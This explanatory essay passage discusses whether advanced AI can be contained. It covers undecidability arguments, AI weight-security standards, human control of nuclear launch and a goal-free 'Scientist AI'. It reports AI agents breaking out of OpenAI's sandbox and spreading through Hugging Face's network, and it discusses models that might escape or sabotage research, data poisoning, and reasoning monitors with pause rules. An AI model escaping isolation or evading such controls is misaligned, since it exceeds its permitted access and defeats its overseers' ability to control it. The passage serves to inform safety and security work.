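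Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to a superintelligent machine by assuming that the machine could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Similar reasoning covers many other properties. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, no general test can decide which programs have it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem in a newer argument about whether anyone can verify that a general AI is safe.

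### Why the theorem proves less than its title

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem concerns every possible program, while an engineer needs to know about only one. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. CSER added that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

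That last point is less reassuring than in 2021, because developers now routinely let AI agents write and run their own code. But an operator can limit how long each program runs. If she stops every program after a billion steps, a tester can run the calculating part for a billion steps on an isolated computer and see whether it reaches the harmful instruction. The theorem also strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle we can find out whether it will ever stop. In practice this helps little, because a memory of just 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

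A test can also be cautious and block any program it cannot classify. It would block the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's rule, but that would be little loss. Under the theorem, a test can block every harmful program only if it also blocks some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests are possible, but say their error rate would be small and never zero. All of those errors could be harmless programs that the test blocks.

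In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) agree that nobody can test an arbitrary AI model for safety, but argue that people can build models from operations they have already proved safe. They would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply to this approach that formal proofs work only for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that a machine so restricted could not help with epidemics or poverty. This argument is stronger than the theorem. An engineer may be able to prove that a program never opens a dam while the river is high, but nobody knows how to define harmful advice mathematically. The harder problem is therefore defining harm and predicting what people will do with an answer, and it would remain even if the halting problem had a solution.

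Isolation also doesn't require predicting what a machine will do. A sealed room blocks harmful and harmless outputs alike, so no one has to tell them apart. But this isn't containment by the theorem's definition, because a containment strategy must also let harmless actions through. The paper's title therefore uses "contained" in a much more demanding sense than the popular claim does. The proof itself depends on the assumption, made in its first step, that a computation with no connection to the world cannot hurt anyone.

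The version of the paper released five years earlier, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), concedes that billions of ordinary programs run without any formal guarantee of safety, yet we use our phones every day and no app has started a nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues doubted that this practical safety would extend to a superintelligent machine. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't support their doubt, because it applies equally to phones.

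### What strong isolation costs

An operator who wants to isolate a model also has to prevent theft of its weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model elsewhere without isolation. Rules for protecting weights are therefore the best guide to what strict isolation would require.

A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sets out five security levels for AI developers. According to the talk *Security*, Level 1 protects against amateurs, Level 3 against organised cybercriminals or insiders, and Level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* says the researchers, who included Irregular's chief executive, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer.

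Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed plan for the highest level, Level 5, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft written with advice from security staff at AI companies and former government officials. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029 and concentrate on measures that take years to prepare.

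Under strict isolation, the developer's network has no connection to any outside system. The developer may link its own sites over long distances, but each link must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. Inside the network, the most valuable models run in separate enclaves that accept only code that staff have tested and signed. Programmers cannot experiment interactively in these enclaves, and each enclave must fit in a single building.

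The buildings would be unpleasant to work in. They would have no windows, except where safety rules required them, and shielding would stop radio signals from getting out. Staff could not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. They would enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, would need a constant escort.

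The standard also puts a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. At a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, for example, copying out a model with 2 terabytes of weights would take more than six years, but the same connection could carry about 1,700 words of English every second. The limit therefore protects very well against the theft of a large model but does almost nothing to stop harmful advice.

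Strict isolation would also make research harder. Companies may want to train one model in several data centres, which have to exchange huge amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues say this may be infeasible under their rules, and suggest that couriers could carry encrypted drives between sites each day. An isolated network also cannot serve the public over the internet. The standard is mainly meant for a company that uses its best models to do AI research and would earn less from selling access to them than from what they discover.

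Even this much security would leave gaps. Training data has to come from outside, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a skilled attacker has designed to corrupt a model. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Their draft treats a model that tries to escape or sabotage research as a kind of disloyal insider. Many defences against spies would also hinder such a model, but the draft contains no measures specifically for it.

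A company can lock up a model's weights because they are files, but know-how is harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) examines how to protect the know-how for making better models, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. An employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. A company could therefore keep its own model perfectly isolated while a rival used leaked know-how to build a similar model with an open connection.

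### What OpenAI changed

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its isolation, but not to anything as strict as Level 5. It began moving code written by models into more isolated sandboxes. It also added network barriers so that breaking into one service would no longer be enough to reach the internet, as it had been in July. The company is using its own models to continually attack these barriers and look for weaknesses.

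Other changes concern what people do when a barrier fails. OpenAI must now monitor a model's written reasoning whenever it trains or tests the model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff on call have 30 minutes after receiving a severe alert to show that it is false, or they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually stop the work automatically.

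The 30-minute rule corrects a weakness, since OpenAI had been slow to act on early warnings. It would probably have been quick enough in July, when the agents took hours to spread through Hugging Face's network, but of little use at Knight Capital, which lost about $10 million a minute.

OpenAI also paused some training of models it planned to release and moved staff to security work, and says the changes caused significant costs and delays to its research. This is evidence that developers will accept such costs and delays for better isolation after a serious failure. But the company was adding barriers to a connected system, because agents need access to software to learn to use it.

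### Keeping AI away from the most dangerous systems

People can isolate whatever they least want the machine to control, instead of isolating the machine itself. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

This approach requires little sacrifice. A government can keep a missile's launch controls separate from every AI system without inspecting all those systems or giving up benefits such as antibiotics and flight bookings. The separation also works whether the danger comes from a model's error, a stolen model or an intruder.

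However, the 2024 statement is a weak example, because it is not a treaty and neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it. It also covers only the decision. A president may have a few minutes to respond to a reported attack, and if an AI system produced the report and recommended the response, a human would still formally make the decision. Fuller human control would mean giving the president a way to check the warning without relying on that system.

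Separation is also practical only for a fairly short list of targets. Governments can identify and isolate launch controls, and perhaps the safety equipment in chemical plants. They could not isolate all the email servers, payment systems and routers whose failure can stop hospitals and airports, because those systems have to be connected to do their job.

### Building systems without goals

A different proposal is to build an intelligent machine without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world instead of acting in it. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, helped pioneer the learning methods behind modern AI.

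The system would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For example, if someone asked whether a new antibiotic will damage the liver, the system might put the chance at 3% and explain why. It would have no reason to prefer that the drug succeed.

Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep a system from developing goals. Training would not reward the system for the effects of its answers on the world. The system could also answer questions about an imaginary world in which it does not exist. A prediction can make itself come true, as when a forecast that one candidate will win discourages the other's supporters from voting. Without such measures, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make forecasts that change the result.

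A Scientist AI that worked as intended would give the same answer whatever effect the answer had, so it would not be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, however intelligent it was. Russell's argument about the off switch would not apply to it, because it would have no objective that switching it off could frustrate.

Bengio and colleagues would use it to help human scientists, to do research on building safer AI, and to check the actions of AI agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. This could replace the 240 human reviewers at the antibiotics laboratory, but the allowed chance of harm would have to be very low. If the laboratory allowed any action with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and the model took 2,000 actions a day, each just under that limit, the laboratory could expect a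 serious accident about every five days.

No one has shown that the plan works at scale, and real training only approximates the ideal system it describes. A system without goals can also give dangerous answers that people use for their own goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could withhold answers likely to do harm, but someone would again have to set the limit on acceptable risk.

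A user could also easily make such a system part of an agent. She could ask which action is most likely to make her company a profit, have a simple program carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The system itself would still have no goals, but the whole set-up would pursue profit. Chalmers expected machines limited to answering questions to be a useful first step, but not to remain the only kind for long, because people would eventually build autonomous ones too. Companies already sell AI agents, so a Scientist AI would have to compete with them or be good enough at checking them that their owners were willing to wait for its answer.
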